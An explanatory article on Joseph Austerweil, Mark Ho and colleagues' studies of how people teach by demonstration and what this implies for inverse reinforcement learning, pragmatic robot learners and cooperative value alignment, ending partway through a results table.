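# Joseph Austerweil's research on teaching by demonstration and what it means for machines that learn human values

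## What does a machine assume about the person whose values it learns?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person is trying to achieve from what the person does. These methods produce a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is and stands in for what the person values. IRL is part of value learning, a wider project that aims to have machines learn what people want so that nobody has to write it all down in advance. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) note that designers find it hard to specify the right objective for a system directly, and they list demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as evidence from which a machine could infer the objective instead.

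A machine can infer a person's goals from their behaviour only if it assumes something about how goals lead to behaviour. Work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has usually assumed that the person is simply doing the task, makes occasional random errors, and ignores anyone who may be watching. Such a person is a literal demonstrator. The cognitive scientist Joseph Austerweil and his colleagues have studied a case where these assumptions seem wrong, because the person knows they are being watched and is trying to teach.

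Austerweil began in computer science at Brown University and followed the psychologist Thomas Griffiths to Berkeley for his doctorate, according to Brown University's *Joseph Austerweil*. He did most of his work on teaching at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and left for Chiba Tech in Japan in June 2025, according to Austerweil Lab's *Joseph Austerweil moves to Chiba Tech in Japan* (2025). Mark Ho, then at Brown and later at Princeton, led the three main papers. The computer scientist Michael Littman and the psychologist Fiery Cushman co-authored all three, and the computer scientist James MacGlashan co-authored the first.

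These papers are mostly about people, and their remarks on machines are brief. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues gave training artificial agents as one reason to study demonstrations, and asked whether existing IRL programs learn more from people who mean to teach. Their 2018 follow-up, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, mentions "value alignment", roughly the problem of getting a machine to pursue what its users want, in a survey of related work. The general discussion in the journal version, *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), concerns human communication, imitation and culture. Milli and Dragan, at Berkeley, took the 2016 data and asked what a machine could safely assume.

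### From a reward function to behaviour

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step. A state is a situation the person can be in, such as standing on one square of a park, and an action is a move available there. A transition rule determines which state follows, and the reward function R assigns a number to what happens. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. Most versions also include a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

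Reward alone doesn't reliably predict what a sensible person will do next, because most steps towards a goal earn nothing in themselves. The action value, Q(s, a), also counts later rewards. It is the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Suppose someone stands two steps from a gate, reaching the gate is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. Neither a step towards the gate nor a step away from it earns anything immediately. The step towards it has a Q of 9, because the 10 arrives one move later, while the step away has a Q of about 7.3, because the 10 arrives three moves later.

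A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest Q. People don't, so the usual model adds noise:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum over all available actions turns the numbers into probabilities. This is the noisy-choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The parameter λ sets how noisy the person is. With λ at 1, the walker steps towards the gate about 85 percent of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 97 percent, and at 10 it is 54 percent, close to a coin toss. As λ approaches zero the best action becomes certain. (The 2016 paper calls λ an "inverse temperature", but it behaves as an ordinary temperature, and the 2018 paper names it that way. Other authors use a parameter β that runs in the opposite direction, so that a high β means a consistent person.)

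*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this rule as the standard model of human decision-making, including in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a program infers a reward function from people's choices between pairs of a language model's outputs. This method normally holds the rationality parameter fixed, which treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform random noise, even when it comes from a systematic bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that a person would have to know the action values perfectly to follow the rule exactly. The rule therefore accounts for mistakes in choosing an action but not for mistaken beliefs about its consequences.

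### From behaviour back to a reward function

IRL runs the model in reverse, inferring a reward function from behaviour. Its founding paper, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, gave two reasons for doing this, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes: reward functions might help to model how humans and animals learn, and a machine could use an inferred one to behave well in the same domain. Ng and Russell also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a policy, which lists what to do in each state. For example, "get to the gate, avoid the flower beds" covers many states at once.

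Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so a machine that assumed a perfect planner could never rule it out. Under the noisy-choice rule, someone with nothing to gain would move at random, so a person who heads steadily for the gate is evidence against a zero reward. Some ambiguity remains, so the natural output is a probability distribution over reward functions.

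Bayes' rule supplies it. The machine starts with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward function. For each candidate it asks how likely the observed actions would have been, multiplying the noisy-choice probabilities of the separate steps together. It then weighs the candidates against each other:

P(R | actions) = P(actions | R) P(R) / Σ P(actions | R′) P(R′)

The denominator sums over all the candidates R′. The learner's belief shifts towards candidates that made the observed behaviour likely and away from those that did not. A literal learner updates its beliefs this way while assuming that the demonstrator is literal.

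Milli and Dragan have a small example that shows the machinery at work. A robot has to find out whether walking on the grass is fine or off limits. It already knows that pavement is always fine, and it watches one person walk to a goal. If grass is fine, both routes are equally good and a literal demonstrator takes either with probability 1/2. If grass is off limits, she always keeps to the pavement. Give the two possibilities even prior odds, and suppose that she takes the pavement. Then

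P(off limits | pavement) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

The robot considers "off limits" more likely but is far from sure, which seems right, since a person with no reason to avoid the grass would have done the same thing half the time. A single step on the grass would have led the robot to conclude that walking there was allowed. The probability that the grass is off limits rises to 4/5 after two walks on the pavement and 32/33 after five. This calculation treats each walk as a fresh choice, so someone who takes the pavement out of habit would make the robot nearly certain of a rule that may not exist.

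The word "always" in the example implies an assumption about noise. Suppose instead that stepping on forbidden grass lowers Q by 2 points for the walker, and that λ is 1. She then keeps off it 88 percent of the time. One walk on the pavement now puts the robot's estimate that the grass is off limits at 64 percent, and one walk across the grass still leaves a 19 percent chance that she was breaking a rule. With λ at 2, those figures become 59 and 35 percent. The robot draws weaker conclusions from the same walks because it expects more slips.

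So a wrong λ makes the robot too sure or not sure enough when it has a short list of candidates. The same error has a milder effect when rewards can take any size. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the expert's randomness differs from what the learner assumes, the mismatch only rescales the reward. If the person's λ is 2 and the machine assumes 1, it infers rewards half their true size, in the right order. This is among the mildest forms of misspecification, the general name for a mismatch between how a person behaves and how the machine assumes she behaves. Teaching is a different sort of mismatch, because a teacher's odd-looking actions aren't errors and changing λ doesn't account for them.

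### Evidence from a teacher

Psychologists had already worked out how learning changes when the evidence comes from someone who wants to help. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, observe that most models of learning explicitly or implicitly treat examples as the product of a fairly uninformative random process. (Austerweil followed Griffiths to Berkeley.) A teacher, by contrast, picks examples on purpose. Many examples may be equally true of a concept, but some do far more to rule out the alternatives.

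In the 2016 paper, Ho and colleagues use the concept "even numbers" as an example. As random draws with replacement, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally probable, but no sensible teacher would use the first. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 202, and a learner who assumes the examples are random draws from the concept is considering only "even numbers" and "the number 2". There are 101 even numbers, so three 2s in a row have a probability of about one in a million if the concept is "even numbers" and are certain if it is "the number 2". The learner will therefore settle on the wrong concept. The examples 2, 18 and 202 would rule out "the number 2".

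Shafto and his co-authors put the teacher's choice of data d, given that the true hypothesis is h, into one line:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The teacher favours data that would lead the learner more strongly to the truth, and α sets the strength of this preference. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among examples that fit the concept. At α = 1, the chance of picking an example is proportional to the belief in the right answer that it would produce, so the teacher of even numbers would choose {2, 18, 202} about a million times as often as {2, 2, 2}. As α grows without limit, the teacher picks only the best examples. Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1 throughout. They didn't assume a perfect teacher because such a teacher would have to know exactly how the learner thinks, and a teacher who is slightly wrong about that does better by giving weight to good examples even when they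 aren't the best.

A learner who knows about the teacher can use this too, by replacing the random process in Bayes' rule with P_teacher(d | h). The teacher's choice and the learner's inference now depend on each other. One way to solve the two equations is to start from random sampling and alternate between them until the probabilities stop changing. The model describes where such reasoning would end up, and Shafto and his co-authors explicitly leave open whether people go through the steps.

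They tested it first with a "rectangle game", played by 73 undergraduates at the University of Louisville. Eighteen of them started as teachers. Each saw a rectangle on a board and clicked on two points to help an imagined learner find it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. The teachers mostly chose points that narrow down the rectangle's position and size. Random clicking would have spread the inside points evenly, but after an adjustment for area, 87 percent of them fell in the corners. On the same measure, 97 percent of the outside points fell in the band nearest the rectangle's edge.

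The learners' results were a little less consistent. Students who believed a teacher had picked two points inside a rectangle drew it with those points near the corners, while students without a teacher did not. But when one point was inside and the other outside, only students who had first played the teacher showed the corner pattern. The comparison is also flawed, since the students without a teacher chose their own points and so differed from the others in their evidence as well as their beliefs about it.

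A second experiment separates the two. Eighty-four people in Berkeley looked at three "widgets", cards showing a line of a certain length, and rated whether lines of other lengths were widgets too. Earlier participants had picked some of the sets of three to teach the category, and the other sets were drawn at random. Independently of the real source, the instructions said either that a teacher had chosen the cards or that they were random. People who were told that a teacher had chosen them generalised less widely, and this effect did not depend detectably on where the cards really came from. This makes sense if a teacher would have taken care to show the extremes. It is probably the paper's most relevant result for IRL, because people's beliefs about why they were shown the evidence changed what they concluded from it.

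It is less clear how far the model extends beyond small, clean tasks like these. It treats both parties as ideal Bayesian reasoners. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), co-authored by Austerweil and Ho, calls that assumption potentially problematic. The researchers recruited 791 people online to train simulated dogs with rewards and punishments. An ideal teacher who knew how the dog learned would need 11 steps on average, whatever the dog's learning rate and discount factor. Human teachers did relatively well with dogs that learned fast and gave little weight to later rewards, though still worse than the ideal. People seem to make assumptions about how the learner works, and these may not match the machine they are teaching. The paper offers this as guidance for engineers who want to build agents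 that people find intuitive to teach.

Ho, Austerweil and their co-authors extended the idea of purposeful teaching from examples to actions, with the demonstration in place of the example and the reward function in place of the concept. A pedagogic demonstrator chooses actions partly for what an observer will infer from them. The observer therefore also has to work out whether actions are "merely literal or also communicative", as Ho and colleagues put it in their 2020 paper. The robot beside the lawn saw a person walk along the pavement, and it has to infer whether she was just getting to the other side or had picked that route for the robot's benefit.

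## How do people act when they show a task instead of just doing it?

In 2016, Ho and colleagues built Pedagogical Inverse Reinforcement Learning, a three-step model of how a person would walk if she were teaching.

The first step is doing. The noisy-choice rule gives each whole path j a probability P_doing(j | R) under a reward function R. Next comes an observer's inference about doing. A literal learner who starts with even odds on every candidate sees the path and arrives at P_observing(R | j). The last step is showing, where Ho and colleagues took the teaching rule of Shafto and his co-authors and put paths in place of examples:

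P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

As before, a higher α means a choosier teacher. She imagines her observer as a literal learner, who doesn't know that she is teaching.

In their supplement, Ho and colleagues work through a grid of six squares, with the start in the middle of the bottom row and two possible goals, X and Y, in the top corners. A person heading for X can go left and then up, or up and then left. Both routes take two moves, so someone who is just doing the task has no reason to prefer either. But a person heading for Y might also go up first, and would be unlikely to go left first. With the numbers from the earlier gate example (a goal worth 10, γ at 0.9, λ at 1), a literal learner who has seen only the first move is 85 percent sure of X after a step left and 50 percent sure after a step up. A literal demonstrator would go left 46 percent of the time. If a teacher applied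 the showing rule to the first move alone, she would go left 56 percent of the time with α at 1, and 93 percent with α at 5.

Once the walk ends on X, either route has made the goal more or less clear. One of the six conference reviewers, whose reports on the draft by Ho and colleagues are public, reasonably asked why anyone would bother to disambiguate goals that are distinct and far apart. With α set to 1, as in the predictions for the first experiment, a route that leaves the observer 99 percent sure is barely more probable than one that leaves him 98 percent sure. The model therefore predicts that a teacher will favor the clearer route only slightly.

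### Three possible goals

People who were showing a goal tended to choose moves that made it clearer to an observer. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and lost one to missing data. Each person moved around a small grid with a reward at one of three places, marked %, # and &. After a practice block, the Do group was told where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. The Show group was told to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did after seeing their moves. Everyone played nine rounds, three for each goal.

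When the goal was &, a person could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first looks like a trip to # for longer, so the model favours going up first. The researchers counted a path as "showing" if it entered & from the left or % from above. On average, the Show group took such paths in 1.82 of 3 rounds (61%), and the Do group in 1.05 (35%). The instruction to teach clearly changed what people did, but the teachers still took the less informative route about 40% of the time.

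For the third goal, #, the model predicts no difference between the groups, but the researchers noticed that people in the Show group seemed to swerve more on the way there. They counted the rounds with more than one change of direction and found an average of 0.83 in the Show group and 0.26 in the Do group (p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues suggest that people may zigzag to signal that they are heading "directly" for the goal. Because they ran this test after noticing the pattern, its result deserves less weight than the main result. A reviewer asked how the model would have to change to produce swerving, and the published paper leaves that open.

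A different reviewer doubted that the model of doing matched human behaviour as closely as the draft's figure suggested, because that figure, like the published one, showed only the two most probable routes. For a goal two squares across and two up, a person who chose evenly between equally good steps would zigzag about half the time, but the Do group rarely zigzagged on the way to #. People who are just doing a task seem to prefer straight lines, and the model has no penalty for turning.

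### Three colours, safe or dangerous

People had more to teach in the second experiment. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round and earned points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or lost the player 2 points a step, which makes eight possible reward functions. Learning what the colours do helps an observer on other grids too. Ho and colleagues later pointed out that if only the present grid counted, the best demonstration would be to walk the best route and let the observer copy it.

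Of 60 recruits, 58 had usable data. All of them first practised as learners, finding out which colours were safe by stepping on them and then applying this on a new grid. They did so for all eight reward functions. In the main task the researchers told everyone which colours were safe. The Show group also heard that a partner would watch their moves without seeing their points, then play on another grid, and that the partner's winnings would add to their own bonus. (In the end the researchers paid the teachers as if their partners had done as well as possible.)

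People in the Do group took efficient routes. Those in the Show group wandered, but in specific ways. They passed through several safe colours, stayed on a safe colour when white tiles were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Ho and colleagues measured the variety of colours with entropy, which is higher when someone spreads their visits more evenly, and found 0.50 for the Show group against 0.39 for the Do group. After reaching their first coloured tile, teachers spent 87 percent of their visits on coloured tiles, against 82 percent. They also returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, against 0.10. (The printed standard errors for the revisits imply a t statistic of nearly 6, while the paper reports 2.82. The difference is significant on either figure.)

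The groups did not differ detectably in points won. This suggests that the detours weren't careless, since careless steps would sometimes have landed on dangerous tiles. But it is weak evidence about whether people will give anything up to teach. As one of the reviewers of Ho and colleagues pointed out, a long walk over safe tiles earned exactly as much as a short one, so people lost only time by teaching.

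Another reviewer asked whether people in the Show group might just be acting more randomly. The published paper addresses this by fitting λ separately for each group and reward function, which lets the literal model be as noisy as the data require. The literal model still fitted the Show paths worse than the pedagogic model did, but it fitted the Do paths better. The pedagogic model had four adjustable numbers and the literal model had one, and the comparison carried no penalty for the extra three. This makes the Show result less impressive than it looks and the Do result more impressive, since the literal model fitted the Do paths better despite having fewer adjustable numbers.

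### What an ordinary IRL program learned from the paths

The 2016 result most relevant to machines came from running maximum-likelihood IRL, an existing algorithm, on these paths. The algorithm searches for the reward values that would make the observed path most probable if the person were just doing the task. It can give each colour any value in a continuous range, whereas the pedagogic model considers only eight combinations.

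The algorithm learned the true rewards better from Show paths than from Do paths, whether the paths came from people or from the models. Ho and colleagues give the size of the gain only in a figure, as the average distance between the learned and true reward values. A reviewer of the draft had suggested reporting how many points an agent would collect by acting on what it had learned. That would have been more useful, since a small error in a colour's reward value may or may not change which route is best.

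So a literal learner did better with teachers even though it was wrong about what they were doing. A plausible reason is that teachers go out of their way to touch every safe colour, while an efficient path may cross only one and reveal little about the other two.

It probably also helped that the researchers did not let the algorithm give a positive value to any tile except the goal. Someone who loops over cyan three times looks a lot like someone who enjoys being on cyan, but the algorithm could not interpret the path that way. The advantage of Show paths might well be smaller for a program that could.

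### A teacher who also cares about the task

The 2016 model of a teacher is strange because its rule for showing has no term for points. The model selects an informative path from a list of paths that a literal demonstrator might take, and the task affects the choice only through that list. The list is also a problem, because the researchers had to cap its paths at between 7 and 11 moves for the colour experiment, although some participants took more than 25.

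In 2018 Ho and colleagues replaced the list with a demonstrator who plans move by move. Each move earns her

task reward + κ × (observer's belief in the truth after the move − belief before it)

The weight κ sets how much she cares about being understood. When κ is zero, she is a literal demonstrator. When κ is 10, a move that raises the observer's belief in the true reward function from 50 to 70 percent is worth 2 points, just enough to offset the penalty for stepping on a dangerous tile. The 2016 model could not represent a trade-off like this.

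To account for loops, the model also has to define a state differently. Normally the state in this task is just the square the person is standing on, and her policy gives the same action probabilities every time she stands there. Such a policy can't specify that she cross between orange and cyan twice and then leave for the goal. In the 2018 model, the state is the square together with the observer's current belief. After two crossings the observer's belief has changed, so the person is in a new state and can act differently on the same square.

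The demonstrator also discounts later gains, so it is worth convincing the observer early. This may better answer the reviewer who saw no point in disambiguating, because the observer can learn the goal from a revealing first move instead of waiting until she reaches it.

Ho and colleagues refitted the 2016 colour data with this model to test whether the literal model could account for the paths on its own. They used a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether a richer model improves the fit by more than its extra parameters would by chance. The test rejected the literal model for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show group and one of the eight in the Do group.

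Ho and colleagues published the journal version, *Communication in Action*, in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* in November 2021, after circulating a preprint in December 2020. Its first experiment appears to be a stricter analysis of data from the same 58 people, not a replication. This time Ho and colleagues fitted the models to each person separately. The test did not reject the literal model for the Do group (p = 0.15) but did reject it for the Show group (p below 10⁻³⁹). The fitted weight on the observer's beliefs, the counterpart of κ, averaged 5.31 in the Show group and 2.55 in the Do group. Perhaps some people in the Do group behaved a little like teachers, though a flexible model will usually fit some pattern in any data.

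### Risky jumps

The journal paper's second demonstrator experiment was new, and in it people had to give up points to teach. Eighty people on Mechanical Turk, 41 of them in the Show group, had to reach a goal worth 50 points. They lost 1 point for every step and 10 for every red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried a person two squares instead of one, over whatever lay between. Strong jumpers did this three times in four and weak ones one time in four. The kind varied by round, and everyone knew which kind they had. Each person in the Show group had a partner who would have to say which kind it was, and the person showing would win or lose 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

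A person can teach an observer whether the jumpers are strong or weak in two ways. She can jump repeatedly where it's harmless, so that the observer sees how often the jumps work. Or she can try to jump over a red tile. That loses 2.5 points on average if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak, so someone who tries it probably knows that they are strong. Even a failed attempt is informative, but only to an observer who thinks about why she made it.

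Ho and colleagues simulated two teachers, one for an observer who learns only from the outcomes of jumps and one for an observer who also reasons about the teacher's intentions. Both jumped more than a literal demonstrator would, but only the second took more risky jumps. People behaved like the second teacher. The Show group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the Do group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. This seems to be the best evidence in the three papers that people plan around what an observer will infer about their reasons. With 50 points depending on the partner's answer, though, giving up a few points to teach was an easy choice.

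The model fits were less clear-cut than in the colour task. The test rejected the literal model for both groups, although far more strongly for the Show group (a χ² of 1,328 against 174). When the researchers randomly shuffled people between the groups 10,000 times, no shuffle produced as large a gap in the average test statistic as the real grouping. So the belief-based model explains more about teachers, but the literal model did not fully account for people who were only doing this task.

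### How far this extends beyond small grids

The evidence on demonstrators comes from 197 people recruited online, counting the colour experiment once. Everyone in the Show groups was explicitly told to teach and offered a bonus for doing it well. They knew exactly what the observer was unsure about (three places, eight colour schemes or two kinds of jumper), and they had just practised the learner's side of the game. A person showing a household robot how to load a dishwasher has none of these advantages. In 2018 Ho and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem. Their model treats the effect of each move on the observer's beliefs as certain and known to the demonstrator, which they say is rarely true in reality.

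Some evidence comes from ordinary movements. *Toward the markerless and automatic analysis of kinematic features* describes an experiment by Trujillo and colleagues in which people performed 31 everyday actions, such as brushing their hair or folding paper. All of them believed that someone was watching, but only some believed that the watcher wanted to learn from them. Those people made larger vertical movements and broke their actions into more parts, a difference that being watched can't explain. A 2025 paper, *Signers and Speakers Show Distinct Temporal Kinematic Signatures*, lists several other studies that found bigger or more exaggerated movements when people meant to communicate. These findings support the general claim that showing differs from doing, but they don't test whether people choose their movements by anything like the calculation in the model.

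Untrained people also don't seem to teach as well as they could. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, wrote an algorithm that picks the most informative demonstrations for navigation tasks, and used it to produce instructions for human teachers. The instructions helped. None of the grid experiments measured how often people start teaching without being asked.

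### What a literal learner could misread

When a move doesn't serve the task, a literal learner can conclude only that the person slipped or that the task is different from what it had supposed. Ho and colleagues illustrate the first mistake with an example from developmental psychology, in which an experimenter tidying a table sets a block down on some paperclips and the paperclips stick to it. An observer who thinks she is only tidying can still learn something from the paperclips, but her action looks like noise. Ho and colleagues illustrate the second mistake with a parent who folds shoelaces into clear "bunny ears" for a child. A naive observer can explain the ears only as part of tying the shoe.

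In the colour task, a loop could lead to either mistake. In the gate example, a literal demonstrator steps away from the gate about 15 percent of the time, so three such steps have a probability below half a percent. A learner that can adjust λ might infer that the teacher is careless and give less weight to everything she does, including her most careful moves. A learner with a fixed λ would look for a reward function that makes the tile attractive in itself. If it didn't already know that white tiles are neutral, it might also infer that she dislikes them, because she keeps to the coloured ones.

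The risky jumps could mislead a literal learner about something the teacher wasn't trying to teach. Observers in that experiment already knew that landing on a red tile lost 10 points, but a machine might know only how the jumpers work and have to infer how bad the red tiles are. It would see a person jump over them again and again when she could have gone around. She does this to make a point about the green tiles, but the machine would infer that she hardly minds landing on red.

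## What does a learner gain by treating a demonstration as teaching?

A pragmatic learner assumes that the demonstrator is pedagogic. It still uses Bayes' rule, but it calculates how likely each action would be if the demonstrator were teaching the task instead of just doing it. The term "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. If a friend tells you that he ate some of the pizza in the fridge, his words are true even if he ate all of it. You would still expect to find a slice, because otherwise he would have said "all". Ho and colleagues use this example in their 2020 paper and argue that people interpret demonstrations similarly.

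In the grass example, a literal robot that sees someone keep to the pavement puts the probability that the grass is off limits at 2/3. Milli and Dragan assume that a pedagogic demonstrator always walks on the grass if that is fine, because one step on it settles the question for a literal robot. A pragmatic robot that sees her on the pavement can therefore rule out that the grass is fine:

P(off limits | pavement) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

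A literal robot would never become completely certain, however many such walks it saw.

The result is weaker if the teacher is less strict. Suppose she follows the showing rule with α at 1 and the grass is fine to walk on. Walking on it would make a literal robot certain that it is fine, while taking the pavement would leave the robot's belief that it is fine at 1/3, so she takes the grass three times in four. A pragmatic robot that sees her take the pavement now assigns a probability of 4/5 to the grass being off limits, which a literal robot reaches only after seeing two walks on the pavement. If the teacher expects a pragmatic robot, and the robot takes that into account, the probability rises to 6/7. Another round of this reasoning raises it to 8/9.

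A pragmatic learner can also explain the loops in the colour task, because a teacher would loop over cyan to show it is safe.

### Do people learn this way?

Ho and colleagues tested this by showing the paths from the colour experiment to new participants. Each of the 58 demonstrators had produced one path for each of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours, which gave 464 paths. Each new participant watched a single path, judged whether orange, purple and cyan were safe, and rated their confidence. Half of them also read that their partner was "trying to show you which colors are safe and dangerous". The path could come from either group of demonstrators, so this statement was false about half the time.

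Show paths multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.5, and the instruction multiplied them by about 1.14 (p just under 0.05). These figures are odds ratios, although in both 2018 and 2020 Ho and colleagues describe them as increases in accuracy. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80 percent of the time, the Show path would raise accuracy to about 86 percent and the instruction would raise it to about 82 percent.

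Telling people that their partner was teaching raised their confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. The better evidence in Show paths raised it by about as much, 3.3 points, but improved their answers much more. The researchers found no sign that the instruction helped more when the partner really was teaching. Their simulated observers showed a similar general pattern, so this result doesn't count against the model.

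In the jumper task, the instruction made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.90). The 320 observers each watched all 16 rounds of one demonstrator and said whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Seeing Show paths multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. (The paper reports 2.31, but its regression coefficient of 0.90 gives 2.46.) Neither the paths nor the instruction detectably changed confidence. Ho and colleagues suggest that the instruction could add little because observers chose between only two possibilities instead of eight and the Show paths were already so much clearer.

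In both tasks, learners gained more from the teacher's choice of path than from knowing that she was teaching. This fits Ho and colleagues' 2016 finding that an ordinary IRL program learns better from Show paths.

Interpretation seems to matter more in some studies of children. The paperclip example comes from a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman, which Ho and colleagues later modelled. Some children saw the experimenter drop the magnetic block on the paperclips and say "Oops!", others saw him place it there deliberately, and a third group first heard "Look, watch this". All the children then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds in the third group explored the blocks for longer and tried more often to pick up paperclips. The researchers detected no difference between the other two groups, and three-year-olds didn't show the same pattern.

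A literal observer in the model treats placing the block as noise, just like dropping it. A pragmatic observer infers that the experimenter wanted to show what the block does, and so becomes surer that blocks of this kind are magnetic. Ho and colleagues fitted this account to known results, so the fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be, although they found the same pattern across a range of settings.

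People don't always announce that they are teaching, so Ho and colleagues also simulated an observer who starts unsure whether the demonstrator is teaching and infers it from her path. After watching real paths, this observer gave teaching a higher probability for the Show group than for the Do group, by about 9 percentage points in the colour task and 17 in the jumper task.

### Why a person would teach a robot

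Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) gives a person a reason to teach without the separate reward for being understood that the 2018 model requires. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a person and a robot. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both start with the same prior over possible reward functions. Only the person knows which reward function is the real one, but both players receive the reward it assigns. The robot's aim is to get the person what she wants. If she wants coffee, the robot should try to get her some rather than start wanting coffee for itself.

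The person should teach whenever the robot's better choices later are worth more to her than what she gives up now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items, in any mix. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1. A robot that expects such an expert infers that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each. These are worth 50 to her, 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

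One of each is better for her than two staples whenever

1 + 50 > 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ)

which holds when θ is above 41/92. By the same reasoning, it beats two paperclips when θ is below 51/92. A person who takes the robot into account therefore makes one of each for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, while an expert does so only at exactly 0.5. This proves that acting as an expert isn't always the best response to a robot that expects an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert demonstrations.

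The robot doesn't have to be pragmatic for this to work. A robot that knew she was teaching would take one of each to mean that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55, but it would still make 50 of each.

The paper's larger test also pairs a teacher with a literal robot. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid, and the robot must then collect reward alone from a random starting point. The reward depends on either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known place. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 sets of reward values and compared an expert with a teacher who had an approximate model of how the robot learns. In their illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, while the teacher visits both areas of high reward. The robot lost less reward after watching the teacher than after watching the expert, and its estimate of the reward function was closer to the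 truth (F above 962 on every measure, p < 0.0001). The sizes of these gains appear only in a figure.

Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise in the demonstration. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path. If it expects perfection, the teacher can't show it which of the many reward functions that share the same best path is right.

### Robots that expect to be taught

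Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built a robot that does assume a teacher. They started from the noisy-choice rule and made the action value depend on the robot's belief b as well as on the state. Leaving out the robot's own move, the person's choice and the robot's update are

P(a | s, b, R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a; R))

b′(R) ∝ P(a | s, b, R) b(R)

A high β means the person chooses consistently. The two lines depend on each other because an action's value depends on how the robot will interpret it, and that interpretation depends on how likely the person was to choose the action. Fisac and colleagues look for a solution that satisfies both, working backwards from the last step of the task.

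In one example from a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A pragmatic robot, which treats her actions as teaching, infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to work out what she wants, so the pragmatic robot's advantage comes only from how it interprets them.

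With four recipes and β = 5, a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot made the right dish 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for a literal pair. The figures were 70 and 38 percent at β = 2.5, and only 29 and 24 percent at β = 1, where the person's choices were so noisy that the robot could learn little from them. Each comparison changes both the person and the robot, so it can't show which change made the difference. Fisac and colleagues say they have shown that value alignment is possible in practice, but that claim seems too strong for a test with no human participants.

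They also point out that a game can have more than one solution. If a person has a red button and a blue button for requesting red and blue objects, pressing the red button to request a blue object works just as well if both players expect it. A robot trained on one convention would misread a cooperative person who follows the other.

CIRL was also hard to compute. The original method for solving it treats the person and the robot as one planner, which has to choose both the robot's action and a rule for what the person would do under every possible reward function. With four recipes and four actions there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules, and combining them with the robot's four actions gives 1,024 options at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces these options to the robot's four actions.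 A Bellman update calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. Because the person knows the reward function, the planner can consider a particular plan for the robot and calculate her best response for each recipe directly. In a problem with three recipes and two ingredients, this reduced the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The method also lets the planner assume a person who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on the action values.

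Malik and colleagues then separated the effects of teaching and interpretation, again with simulated people. This table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the right recipe, with four recipes and three ingredients:

| Person | Pragmatic robot, expects no errors | Pragmatic robot, expects errors | Literal robot, expects no errors | Literal robot, expects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
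| Teaches, some errors | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Doesn't teach, no errors | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Doesn't teach, some errors | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

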